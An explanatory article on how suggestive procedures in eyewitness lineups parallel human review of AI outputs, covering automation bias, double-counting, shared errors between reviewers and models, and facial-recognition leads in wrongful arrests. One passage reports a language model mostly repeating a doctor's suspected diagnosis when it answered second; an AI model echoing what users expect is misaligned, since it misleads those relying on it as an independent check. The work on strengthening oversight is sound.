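# Human reviewers who treat AI outputs as evidence, and what eyewitness research teaches about them

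## What does eyewitness research mean by a suggestive procedure?

A check on a judgment is useful only if the reviewer could have reached a different answer. People who review artificial intelligence (AI) systems often see the system's answer before forming their own, and seeing it can influence their judgment of whether it is right. Psychologists have studied the same problem since the 1970s in police identification procedures, where an officer suspects someone and asks a witness whether the suspicion is right.

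An eyewitness identification is a witness's decision that a person they now see, in person or in a photograph, is the person they saw earlier. The research deals with strangers, usually seen once and briefly, because people are much better at recognising faces they already know. Mistaken identifications have put innocent people in prison. DNA testing has cleared more than 375 people in the United States after conviction, and mistaken eyewitnesses helped convict about 70% of them, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence for US judges.

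### How a lineup works

In a lineup, a witness views one suspect, live or in photographs, among several fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. American police mostly use sets of six photographs, while British lineups commonly have nine faces. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by picking nobody.

Fillers reduce the harm from guessing, because if a witness picks one, the police know at once that the witness is wrong, and nobody is charged. In a fair six-person lineup, where no face stands out, a witness who remembers nothing and picks at random has a one-in-six chance of picking the suspect and a five-in-six chance of picking a filler.

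Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, put this reasoning into a formal model. Suppose the culprit is not in the lineup. The witness notices his absence with probability *d*. A witness who fails to notice may pick the suspect because the suspect's photograph stands out (probability *b*), and failing that may simply guess (probability *g*), with the guess falling on each of the six faces equally often. The chance that an innocent suspect gets picked is then

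(1 − *d*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *g* ÷ 6].

As a hypothetical example, suppose a witness notices nothing (*d* = 0) and guesses 60% of the time. In a fair lineup (*b* = 0), the witness picks the innocent suspect 10% of the time and a filler 50% of the time. If the suspect's photograph stands out enough to make *b* 0.3, the witness picks the suspect 37% of the time and a filler 35% of the time. The witness's memory is no worse in the second case, but some errors that would have fallen on fillers, and been recognized as errors, now fall on the suspect and look like correct identifications.

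Real witnesses do guess. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, a report of a 2017 address by the psychologist Gary Wells, gives pooled results from 11 field studies covering 6,734 police lineups. Witnesses picked the suspect in about 41% of the lineups, a filler in 24%, and nobody in 35%, so 37% of all picks were certainly wrong. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023), an expert report for a lawsuit against the Detroit police, puts the figure at nearly 40% for almost 17,000 witnesses. The 11 field studies also allow a rough estimate of how often witnesses guess and pick the suspect by luck, an error that nobody sees. If every filler pick was a guess, and the lineups were fair and had six members, then each filler drew about 5% of the witnesses, and about another 5% would have picked the suspect by luck. That is more than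 a tenth of all suspect picks, and the share would be higher wherever the lineups were unfair.

Witnesses also have trouble noticing that the culprit is missing from a lineup. Wells described an experiment in which he and his colleagues staged a crime for 200 separate witnesses, warned all of them that the culprit might not be in the lineup, and removed him without a replacement for half of them. When the culprit was present, 54% picked him, 25% picked an innocent person and 21% picked nobody. When he was absent, 32% picked nobody and 68% picked an innocent person. So of every 54 witnesses who would have chosen the culprit, around 43 apparently chose an innocent person instead. Wells's explanation is that witnesses tend to look for the person who most resembles the culprit, and they can find one even when the culprit is absent.

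### Where suggestion comes from

Kovera defines suggestive procedures as features of an identification test that the police control and that make a witness more likely to choose someone, rightly or wrongly. More generally, a suggestive procedure is any feature of a test that points a witness or reviewer to the expected answer by means other than the witness's memory or the reviewer's own examination.

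Some of these features make a witness more likely to pick anybody, and in a fair lineup most of the resulting errors fall on fillers. Others push the witness toward the suspect. *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias* (2024), an experiment on lineups with Black suspects, calls the first effect general impairment and the second suspect bias. Suspect bias can produce a correct identification when the suspect is guilty. Researchers call this an illegitimate hit because the procedure led the witness to the right person.

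**The officer who knows.** An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can give it away without meaning to, by a glance, a change of posture or an expression, and a witness who is anxious to help can easily pick up the signal. The remedy is a double-blind lineup, in which neither the witness nor the person running the procedure knows which member is the suspect. (If only the witness is ignorant, the lineup is single-blind.)

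Greathouse and Kovera (2009), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested the effect of an administrator's knowledge with 234 pairs of people, one acting as witness and the other as administrator. The study varied whether the administrator knew who the suspect was, whether the photographs appeared together or one at a time, whether the instructions were biased, and whether the culprit was in the lineup. Witnesses picked the suspect more often when the administrator knew who it was, and the increase was largest when the photographs appeared together and the instructions were biased. Zimmerman, Chorn and colleagues (2017), in *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, found that the administrator's knowledge mattered when the photographs appeared together and a long time had passed since the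 event. Both results suggest that an administrator's cues do the most harm when witnesses can't settle the choice from memory.

*Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*, Palo Alto University's summary of a 2017 research review by Kovera and Andrew Evelo, reports that officers who know who the suspect is mainly sway witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler. This influence is especially harmful because picking a filler would have shown that the witness did not recognise the suspect. The review also found that officers can record the same witness behaviour differently in police reports depending on whether they know who the suspect is. The record of a lineup can therefore be wrong even when nobody has influenced the witness.

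A lineup administrator who doesn't know who the suspect is can still influence a witness. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* reports two experiments, with 77 and 238 witnesses, in which the administrator sometimes remarked that the witness seemed to keep coming back to a particular number. The remark shifted witnesses' choices and confidence even though they knew the administrator had no idea who the suspect was. Such an administrator can steer a witness toward the suspect only by accident, but can still make a hesitant witness sound sure.

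A lineup can be suggestive when its fillers do not fit the witness's description. In 1986 a woman said her attacker had a full beard and a reddish-blond afro. She then picked Leonard Callace, who had a full beard and straight hair, from a lineup in which the other five men had only moustaches. Callace served six years before DNA evidence showed that he was not the attacker. *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016) opens with this case and then measures the effects of such lineups.

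In the experiment, 8,925 participants each watched one of four 30-second films of a staged crime, in which the culprit had a distinctive facial feature. After eight minutes of questionnaires and puzzles, they saw six photographs, with a warning that the culprit might not be there. In about half the lineups he was not. To make a lineup fair, the researchers copied the feature onto every face, blurred that part of every face, or covered it with a black block. In the unfair lineups they left the faces unaltered, so only the suspect had the feature.

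| | Fair lineups (range of the three kinds) | Unfair lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picked the culprit | 28–31% | 57% |
| Culprit present: picked a filler | 34–36% | 19% |
| Culprit present: picked nobody | 35–37% | 25% |
| Culprit absent: picked the innocent suspect | about 9% | 36% |
| Culprit absent: picked a filler | 44–46% | 22% |
| Culprit absent: picked nobody | 45–47% | 43% |

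A police force that looked only at lineups with guilty suspects would think the unfair version a great success, as it nearly doubled the number of culprits caught. But it raised picks of the culprit by about 27 percentage points and picks of the innocent suspect by about 27 points too. The extra picks carried almost no information about guilt. In the fair lineups, witnesses picked a guilty suspect a little over three times as often as an innocent one, and in the unfair lineups only 1.6 times as often. (The 9% is an estimate. The fair lineups had no designated innocent suspect, so the researchers divided all the false picks by six, which assumes that an innocent suspect resembles the culprit no more than the fillers do.)

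Colloff and colleagues attribute the loss to what witnesses pay attention to. A beard or scar that the culprit and the innocent suspect share cannot help anyone tell them apart. When every face in the lineup has that feature, witnesses can see that it is useless and look at something else, but when only one face has it, they rely on it. They also do not seem to notice the loss, since suspect picks from unfair lineups were less accurate than those from fair ones at every level of confidence. *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias* also found more picks of suspects whose features the fillers did not share, but it describes the shift differently, as a separate fault that wrongs guilty and innocent suspects alike, even when witnesses remain equally good at telling the two apart.

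Carlson and Carlson (2025), in *Eyewitness Identification*, report on 22 experiments with 129,479 participants, most of them online. Accuracy fell when the faces were too alike, and matching fillers to the witness's description of the culprit worked better than matching them to the suspect's appearance. If the witness mentioned red hair and a goatee, every face should have both. Other features can vary, and a witness who remembers the culprit can use them. Lineups of three did as well as lineups of six, nine or twelve at separating guilty suspects from innocent ones, although a witness who guesses at random among three faces still has a one in three chance of picking the suspect. The make-up of the lineup mattered much less when participants had a good look at the culprit.

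Lineup instructions are suggestive when they imply that the culprit is present. In an experiment published in 1981, which Kovera recounts, Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism during a lecture to about 350 students. Within the next three days, they asked 100 of the students to find the vandal in a live lineup of five people. Half heard instructions suggesting that he was there, and the others heard that he might not be. When he was absent, 78% of the students who heard the biased instructions wrongly picked someone, compared with 33% of the others. A fair lineup would reduce the risk to an innocent suspect by spreading these errors evenly over the five people, but the biased instructions would still have raised that risk from about 7% to about 16%.

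A hint can also come before the official instructions. Quinlivan, Neuschatz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Pre-Admonition Suggestions Moderate the Effect of Unbiased Lineup Instructions?*, studied what happens when someone has already implied that the culprit is in the lineup. According to Kovera, the later warning that the culprit might not be there worked less well, and witnesses who had heard the hint were more confident, even when they were wrong. The National Academies give the example of an officer who tells a carjacking victim that police have caught someone in the stolen car, then asks the victim to view a lineup. The officer's remark may well be true and kindly meant, but the victim now expects to see the carjacker.

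A showup is an identification procedure in which the witness sees only the suspect and answers yes or no. Police use it shortly after a crime, when someone who fits the description turns up nearby and the witness's memory is fresh. The witness can infer that the police probably had a reason to bring this person over. There are also no fillers, so the six in the formula above becomes a one, and any witness who guesses "yes" identifies the suspect. The US Supreme Court said in 1967 that showups had been "widely condemned". Experiments find more mistaken identifications from showups than from six-person lineups, especially when the innocent suspect resembles the description. Carlson and Carlson also found fair lineups more accurate than showups.

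A lineup is suggestive if police have already shown the witness the suspect's face. Suppose a detective shows a witness a single photograph of a suspect, then puts the same man in a lineup a week later. His is the only familiar face in the lineup, and the witness may forget having seen the photograph and think they remember him from the crime. Psychologists call this error transference. An earlier lineup that included the suspect has the same effect. Using well-chosen fillers and an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't fix the problem, because the suggestion is already in the witness's memory. For this reason John Wixted, Wells and two colleagues argue, in work that the Association for Psychological Science has summarised, that police should test a witness's memory of a given suspect only once.

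These faults tend to occur together. Uriah Courtney received a life sentence after two witnesses to a sexual assault picked his photograph. They had described a man with a goatee. Only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous, and the officer running the procedure knew who the suspect was. The victim said at the time that Courtney's picture was "most similar" and gave her confidence as 60%, but at the trial she was certain. DNA evidence cleared him after eight years and pointed to a man who lived near the scene.

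### Lineups as experiments

Wells and C. A. Elizabeth Luus proposed in 1990 that a lineup is best understood as an experiment. The officer is the experimenter, and the witness is the subject. The hypothesis is that the suspect committed the crime, the instructions are the protocol, and the choice and placement of the fillers are the design. The witness's decision is the data, which the officer must weigh against the hypothesis.

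The comparison with experiments is useful because psychologists already knew a great deal about how experiments go wrong. An experimenter who knows the expected result can lead subjects to produce it, which is why drug trials don't tell patients or doctors who got the drug. A subject who works out the hypothesis may try to confirm it, and so may a witness who has heard that the police have caught the culprit. A showup is a test with no control condition. As Wells put it in 2017, praising a witness for picking the suspect before asking how sure she was amounts to debriefing the participants before taking all the measurements.

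A lineup falls short of a good experiment in some ways. A crime may have only one witness, and each test alters that witness's memory, so the police cannot replace a spoiled lineup as easily as a researcher can recruit another subject. The police also do not know who committed the crime, as a researcher who stages one does, so nobody can simply count how many suspect picks were right in real cases. Most of the evidence for the causes above therefore comes from staged crimes and films, whose participants felt little of the fear of a real victim. The logic carries over to real cases most securely, because a procedure fails to test memory, whatever the witness's state of mind, if it would have produced the same pick from someone with no memory of the culprit.

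### The recommended safeguards

In 2020 six researchers led by Wells published nine recommendations for the American Psychology-Law Society. Four of them repeat advice that Wells and colleagues had given in 1998 in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, a paper that drew on 40 cases in which DNA had cleared a convicted person: the rules on fillers, instructions, blinding and confidence. In brief, the nine ask police to

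1. interview the witness before any lineup;
2. have evidence against the suspect before holding one, and put that evidence in writing;
3. use a double-blind procedure;
4. choose fillers so that the suspect does not stand out;
5. give the witness proper instructions beforehand, including that the culprit may not be present;
6. take a statement of confidence as soon as the witness has decided;
7. record the whole procedure on video;
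8. avoid repeating the test with the same witness and the same suspect;
9. avoid showups where possible, and run them better where they are necessary.

Most of these rules directly address a source of suggestion, but the rule about prior evidence governs who is put in a lineup. In the fair lineups of Colloff and colleagues, witnesses picked about 29% of guilty suspects and 9% of innocent ones. If half of all suspects are guilty, roughly three in four identifications of a suspect are correct. If police put suspects in lineups on hunches and only one in ten is guilty, about one in four identifications is correct, even with the same witnesses and the same fair procedure.

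In their 2025 guide, the National Academies commend the 2020 recommendations and list five that the US National Research Council made to police in 2014: train all officers in eyewitness identification, run lineups double-blind, standardise the instructions, document confidence and videotape the procedure. The agreement between the 2014 and 2025 documents is weaker support than independent agreement would be, because both people who wrote the guide sat on the 2014 committee. Still, the US Department of Justice and the International Association of Chiefs of Police also advise double-blind lineups, and neither has an interest in making identifications harder to get. The guide adds that judges can treat the presence or absence of each safeguard as a clue to whether an identification is accurate.

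Not everyone accepts all the reforms that psychologists have urged. *Comment on Kovera & Evelo (2021)* describes most of the changes in police practice as improvements but disputes some of the advice. Researchers also still disagree about whether witnesses should see photographs together or one at a time. Police practice has not moved in one direction either. In a nationwide survey for the National Institute of Justice, 72% of US police agencies collected confidence statements at showups, down from 85% in 2013.

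Two related terms come from outside lineup research. Contextual bias occurs when case information that is irrelevant to a judgment influences it. For example, a forensic examiner may find a doubtful fingerprint more convincing after hearing that the suspect has confessed. *Cognitive Bias in Line Up Identifications* connects this problem to lineups and cites evidence that knowledge of a case can sway even the interpretation of DNA mixtures. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Reliability is part of the definition because a reviewer should give some weight to an accurate program's answer, whereas a witness should give none to an officer's glance. But a reviewer who finds the AI's answer at the top of a file is in much the same position as a witness at a showup. Both have one candidate to consider, no fillers, and good reason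 to think that somebody already believes the candidate is correct.

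## How much is a reviewer's agreement worth after seeing the AI's answer?

How much a reviewer's agreement adds after they have seen the AI's answer depends above all on how often they would also have agreed with a wrong answer. It also depends on what they are using the AI's output for.

### Leads, evidence and conclusions

Suppose a program marks a patch on a chest X-ray. A radiologist can use the same mark in three ways. They can treat it as a lead, look hard at the patch, and then judge the X-ray itself. They can treat it as evidence, and think disease somewhat more likely because a fairly accurate program marked the patch. Or they can treat it as a conclusion to approve, and click "agree" unless something looks obviously wrong.

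Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, describe a tool designed to supply only leads. It marked features on mammograms (breast X-rays) so that readers would not overlook them, and left the diagnosis to the reader. It showed the marks on low-resolution copies to discourage readers from diagnosing by them. When readers use the tool this way, a false mark wastes a little of their time. But Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would do so. Finding a feature and deciding what it means may not be separate steps for a reader, who may judge a feature differently because the software marked it.

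*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that public bodies increasingly use AI outputs as evidence. One British tool under development extracts themes from the public's replies to government consultations and displays them to policymakers. A policymaker who relies on these themes instead of reading the replies needs to know how often the tool gets a theme wrong and whether the errors would change the policy.

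*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) presents a review page for AI-generated video advertisements that gives reviewers conclusions to approve. AI "judges" check each scene against the product's catalogue photographs and report findings, such as a garbled logo. If the reviewer gives a finding a thumbs up, the page copies it into the reviewer's own answer. On 60 of the advertisements, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the findings, and in 26% when they could not. Some of that gap is surely because the findings drew attention to small defects that people would otherwise overlook. Some of it may be because reviewers approved whatever the page proposed, and the recorded answers look the same in either case.

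### Two ways to compare a lineup with AI review

AI review can be compared to a lineup in two ways that are easy to confuse. The reviewer can be the witness, with the AI as the officer who knows who the suspect is and gives the answer away. Or the AI can be the witness, and the reviewer is more like a juror, who did not see the crime and must decide how much to believe someone who claims to have seen it.

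| Role in a criminal case | Reviewer as witness | AI as witness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | The answer the AI proposes | The answer the user expects |
| Officer who may hint | The AI, or the screen that shows its output | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Witness | The reviewer | The AI |
| Juror | Whoever relies on the reviewer's approval | The reviewer |

Most lineup safeguards protect a judgment while someone is forming it. They include blinding, fillers, a warning that the right answer may be absent, and a statement of confidence before any feedback. These safeguards make sense for a reviewer whose approval is supposed to be a check on the AI. The comparison is imperfect because a witness can't watch the crime again. A reviewer can usually go back to the X-ray or the document, but can't forget the AI's answer before looking again.

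The second comparison has more to do with weighing testimony. The National Academies suggest treating an eyewitness as an instrument, and asking how people will use it, how it works and how well it works. Those are good questions about an AI too, as is a defence lawyer's question of whether anybody led the witness. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which doctors and a language model both diagnosed cases. In a later analysis of 58 of the cases, the model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis when asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back.

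Unlike a human witness, software can be restarted with no memory of the hint. But running it again doesn't produce a second, independent witness. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics five times, without changing anything between runs. Any two runs disagreed on fewer than 3% of the labels, but about 30% of the model's labels differed from those of human coders, so most of the errors recurred from run to run.

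### What a confirmation adds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The criminologist William Thompson explains in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) that some European forensic examiners report their findings as likelihood ratios. They often describe a ratio of 100 as "moderate support" and a ratio of a million as "extremely strong support".

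In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 21,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, so the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 20. An AI flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones, which gives its flag a likelihood ratio of 9. A reviewer working without the AI would flag 80% of the fraudulent claims and 20% of the honest ones, a ratio of 4. If the AI and the reviewer make their errors independently, the ratios multiply to 36, and the odds of fraud for a claim that both flag are 36 to 20, a probability of about 64%.

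Suppose the reviewer sees the flag first and, as a result, confirms 95% of the fraudulent flagged claims and 75% of the honest ones. The reviewer's ratio falls to 95 ÷ 75, or about 1.27. The combined ratio is about 11.4, and the probability of fraud is about 36%.

| Claims in the hypothetical example | Fraudulent | Honest | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| AI flags the claim | 900 | 2,000 | 31% |
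| AI flags it, independent reviewer agrees | 720 | 400 | 64% |
| AI flags it, reviewer who saw the flag agrees | 855 | 1,500 | 36% |

When a reviewer has already seen the AI's flag, their agreement raises the probability of fraud only from 31% to 36%. The most important mistake happens later, when a manager reads that the AI flagged a claim and a reviewer confirmed it. The manager remembers that reviewers are fairly good at spotting fraud, treats the two findings as independent, and puts the chance of fraud at nearly two in three instead of 36%.

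With these numbers, a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the AI still provides useful evidence when they disagree. The reviewer who has seen the flag rejects it for 5% of frauds and 25% of honest claims, so only about 8% of the claims whose flags they reject are fraudulent. For the independent reviewer, the figure is 10%.

Even if reviewers keep thinking about each case, their ratio falls if the AI's flag makes them accept a slightly weaker one. Thompson fitted a statistical model to a large study of fingerprint examiners, who must decide how similar two prints have to be to declare a match. At the standard they applied in the study, a declared match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the standard by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation cuts the ratio to about 250, and lowering it by about one standard deviation cuts it to about 39. Examiners with a high standard already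 catch most true matches, so lowering it adds few more but quickly multiplies the false matches, which were very rare.

Organisations that use AI seldom know the two rates that the calculation needs. Agarwaal and colleagues report that reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The reviewers may have been rubber-stamping, or the AI's flags may have been right more often in the main review. The published figures imply that the AI flagged about 90% of the defective scenes and a third of the sound ones in the set of 120. It flagged 70% of the scenes in the main review. If its error rates were the same there, about 65% of those scenes were defective and about 83% of its flags were right, which would make the reviewers slightly too strict. If it raised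 more false alarms in the main review, the reviewers accepted many of them. Nobody labelled those scenes without seeing the AI's output, so we can't tell from the acceptance rate which happened.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Forensic scientists have argued for years about this problem, which they call double-counting. One piece of evidence adds to the total directly, then again through a second piece that depends on it.

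Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, considers an examiner who reports a match on a doubtful fingerprint only after hearing that the suspect has confessed to touching the object. Confessions are usually true, so the examiner has probably become more likely to be right. But the jury hears about both the confession and the match, and treats them as two independent pieces of evidence. If the confession is false, the jury no longer has an independent check on it. Examiners who use information that improves their own accuracy can therefore make the court more likely to err, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. Even a small influence on the examiner can greatly weaken the evidence. If hearing about confessions raises an examiner's rate of false matches from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and nothing else changes, a reported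 match loses half its value as evidence.

Two pieces of evidence can also reinforce each other in a circle. A Texas jury convicted Josiah Sutton of rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that he could not be excluded as a source of the sample. The analyst knew about the identification before doing the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result before testifying. The result seems to have strengthened a shaky identification. Later DNA testing ruled Sutton out. A doctor who tells a language model the suspected diagnosis and is reassured when it agrees risks the same circularity on a smaller scale.

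Sutton's case was unusual more for its outcome than for the laboratory's working conditions. *Contextual bias and cross-contamination in the forensic sciences*, by Edmond, Tangen and colleagues, reports that laboratories produce most forensic evidence without shielding the analyst from information about the rest of the case.

### Influence and shared error

A reviewer and an AI can make the same mistake through influence, because the reviewer saw the AI's answer, or through shared error, because the item would have misled them both anyway. Hiding the AI's answer prevents mistakes from influence but not from shared error.

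An AI's influence on a reviewer is easiest to see when its output is meaningless. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), researchers assigned confidence scores to faces at random, and participants still thought the face with the highest score looked most like the culprit. Because the scores were unrelated to the faces, errors shared by people and the machine cannot explain the result.

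In the 1980s, software engineers hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, their mistakes would be unrelated and the versions could be used to check one another. John Knight and Nancy Leveson put 27 such versions through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues, who recount the experiment, cite the standard explanation that some inputs are harder than others and cause even differently designed systems to fail. Lookalikes are hard inputs for facial recognition, and both the software and the witness can mistake a stranger for the culprit when the two look very similar.

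The insurance example shows how much this can matter even when the reviewer never sees the AI's flags. Suppose a tenth of the honest claims look suspicious for innocent reasons. The AI flags 55% of these and 5% of the other honest claims, while the reviewer calls 65% of the suspicious-looking ones and 15% of the others fraudulent. Overall, the AI still flags 10% of honest claims and the reviewer still gets 20% wrong, as before. But most of the honest claims that the AI flags are now suspicious-looking ones, so the reviewer wrongly confirms 850 of the 2,000 instead of 400. If the reviewer still confirms 80% of the flagged frauds, a claim that both call fraudulent has a 46% chance of being fraudulent, down from 64%.

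Strigini and colleagues write the general rule for a reader and a machine that both look for a cancer without seeing each other's work:

chance that both miss it = (chance the machine misses it × chance the reader misses it) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the cancers that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the reader, zero if the two are unrelated, and negative if the cancers that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A less accurate machine that is good at finding the cancers people miss may therefore help more than a more accurate one that is good at finding those people already catch.

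*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of both causes. It reports judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a plan is unsafe. Groups of three people working without help were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions. The paper's figures imply that both were wrong on about 22%, and the excess is shared error, since these people had seen no AI answers.

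Other people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before choosing. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the questions it got right, their accuracy rose by about 7 points. We would expect this pattern if Sonnet's answers influenced people's choices. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers did not design the comparison to isolate the effect of the help, and a person can be wrong without having copied the AI. But in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right and made no clear difference where it was wrong.

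Using a second AI as the checker avoids human deference, but two AIs may share more errors than a person and an AI would. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured how closely models and people matched in which of 999 images they judged correctly, in a test of spotting synthetic legal evidence. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between models, but 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Yorke compared eight setups of GPT-4o on the same task. All eight gave the same label on about three-quarters of the questions, but about a fifth of those unanimous labels disagreed with the human coders.

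To measure shared error, the doctor and the model must each answer without seeing the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record doctors' unaided diagnoses, run the model separately on the same cases, and count how often both are wrong. Suppose the doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, so a rate of 1.5% would be about twice the expected overlap. Ruling out such an overlap takes a lot of data. At those error rates, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

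### Isn't it rational to use the AI's answer?

Recommending that a reviewer ignore an accurate AI seems strange, because the reviewer would be throwing away information. Under the principle of total evidence, which philosophers associate with Rudolf Carnap, people should take account of everything relevant they know. Some forensic scientists make a practical version of this argument, that a fingerprint examiner should know the DNA result if knowing it makes the examiner more accurate.

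The insurance example supports them up to a point. A reviewer who checked all 21,000 claims without the AI would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 4,000 honest ones as fraudulent. The AI and the influenced reviewer together flag 855 fraudulent claims and 1,500 honest ones, which is better on both counts. An insurer choosing between only these two arrangements should use the AI and the influenced reviewer. Double-counting doesn't imply that people decide better without AI, and sometimes the best decision is to follow the AI.

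A reviewer can be accurate without adding any evidence to the AI's flag. The psychologist Jeff Kukucka, quoted in Sikorski and Gebharter's *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (2025), imagines a person with no training who always learns the DNA result and reports a fingerprint result that agrees with it. This person would be right quite often, but nobody should call them a fingerprint expert. In the insurance example, a reviewer who approved every flag would be exactly as accurate as the AI on the flagged claims. Their approval would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the insurer would learn nothing from it.

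Sikorski and Gebharter conclude that how much evidence a person should use depends on their job. A judge deciding the whole case should use all of it, but an examiner applying one defined procedure should use only what that procedure is designed to take in, because somebody else will combine the result with the other evidence. Thompson makes the same distinction in medicine between the physician who makes the diagnosis and the specialist who reads one test. In one study he cites, specialists who knew the patient's history and other results before reading heart scans raised many more false alarms.

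Even the person who decides has more than accuracy to consider. The influenced reviewer catches 135 more frauds than the independent one but also wrongly accuses 1,100 more honest customers. Thompson's 2023 article analyzes a similar trade-off in a simplified court system, counting a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The system does best with examiners who declare matches readily if 90% of suspects are guilty, and with strict examiners if 10% are. An examiner who tried to adjust to each case would need a sound view of all the other evidence, but what examiners know of it comes mostly from police and prosecutors.

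There is also a way to let the reviewer see everything without misleading anyone. In *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) consider an examiner who knows another expert's result on the same fingerprints, much like a reviewer who has seen an AI's answer. They argue that this knowledge does no harm, and may help, if the final decision-maker understands that the second opinion already includes the first and doesn't count the first again. Their argument assumes the examiner's verdict settles whether the prints match. Real verdicts are fallible, so the decision-maker also needs to know how often a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer approves it when it is right and how often when it is wrong. An insurer with those two figures could treat the flag and the confirmation as a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 11.4.

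## What goes wrong when facial recognition picks the suspect for a lineup?

A facial recognition search compares one face image with a database and returns the faces most similar to it. When a search gives police a name, they often put that person in a lineup and ask a witness to confirm the match. The confirmation then looks like a second piece of evidence, much as the reviewer's approval did to the insurance manager. But the software and the witness both rely on resemblance to the culprit, so both can pick an innocent person with a similar face.

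### From a surveillance image to a suspect

An officer uploads an image, usually a still from a security camera, and the software converts the face into a faceprint, a set of numbers that describes its features. It compares this faceprint with those in a database, often of arrest or driving licence photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then produces a candidate list, normally with the highest-scoring faces at the top.

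*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) sets out these steps. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, filed the brief to support Porcha Woodruff, who had sued after Detroit police wrongly arrested her for a carjacking. The search in her case returned 73 candidates, and a Detroit police employee testified in another case that a search could return as many as 500. The culprit may be anywhere on the list or missing from it. If the database has no photograph of the culprit, every candidate is the wrong person, and the list may show no sign of this.

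In the standard procedure, a trained examiner then compares the candidates with the original image and passes one to the detective as an "investigative lead", though in some departments officers pick a candidate themselves. The ACLU points out that dozens of the other candidates might also have looked a lot like the culprit. A detective who receives only the lead never sees them, and so has less reason to doubt that the lead is the right person. The detective puts this person's photograph among five fillers and shows all six to a witness. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective may ask for an arrest warrant.

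A lead can also sound more certain each time somebody passes it on. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU staff members, wrote in 2026 about the case of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Somebody had impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a camera image to an email list of police and private investigators, and a member of the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in the first county that facial recognition software had identified her. Police in the other two heard only that someone had "recognized" her and that she was a suspect in the first county's case. A single search by an unnamed person now looked like a recognition backed by another police force. Officers compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. Williams, who had never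 been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

### Why fillers don't protect a lookalike

Fillers protect an innocent suspect only if he resembles the culprit no more than they do. In an ordinary investigation, there is little reason for him to look more like the culprit, since police might suspect him because he owned the getaway car or had quarrelled with the victim. But when a facial recognition search supplies the suspect, he is in the lineup because the software judged his face similar to the culprit's. Kovera made this argument in her expert report on the Detroit case of Robert Williams. The software had chosen Williams's photograph from millions, while the fillers came from pictures that the police had saved, so he very probably looked more like the thief than any of them did.

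*Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* defines a fair lineup as one in which nobody can tell who the suspect is without remembering the culprit. Leonard Callace's lineup didn't meet that definition, because anybody could see that his full beard stood out, but a lineup built around a lookalike can. If all six men have the same build, beard and haircut, a person who never saw the crime can only guess who the suspect is. But a witness who remembers the culprit, even quite well, has a reason to pick the lookalike.

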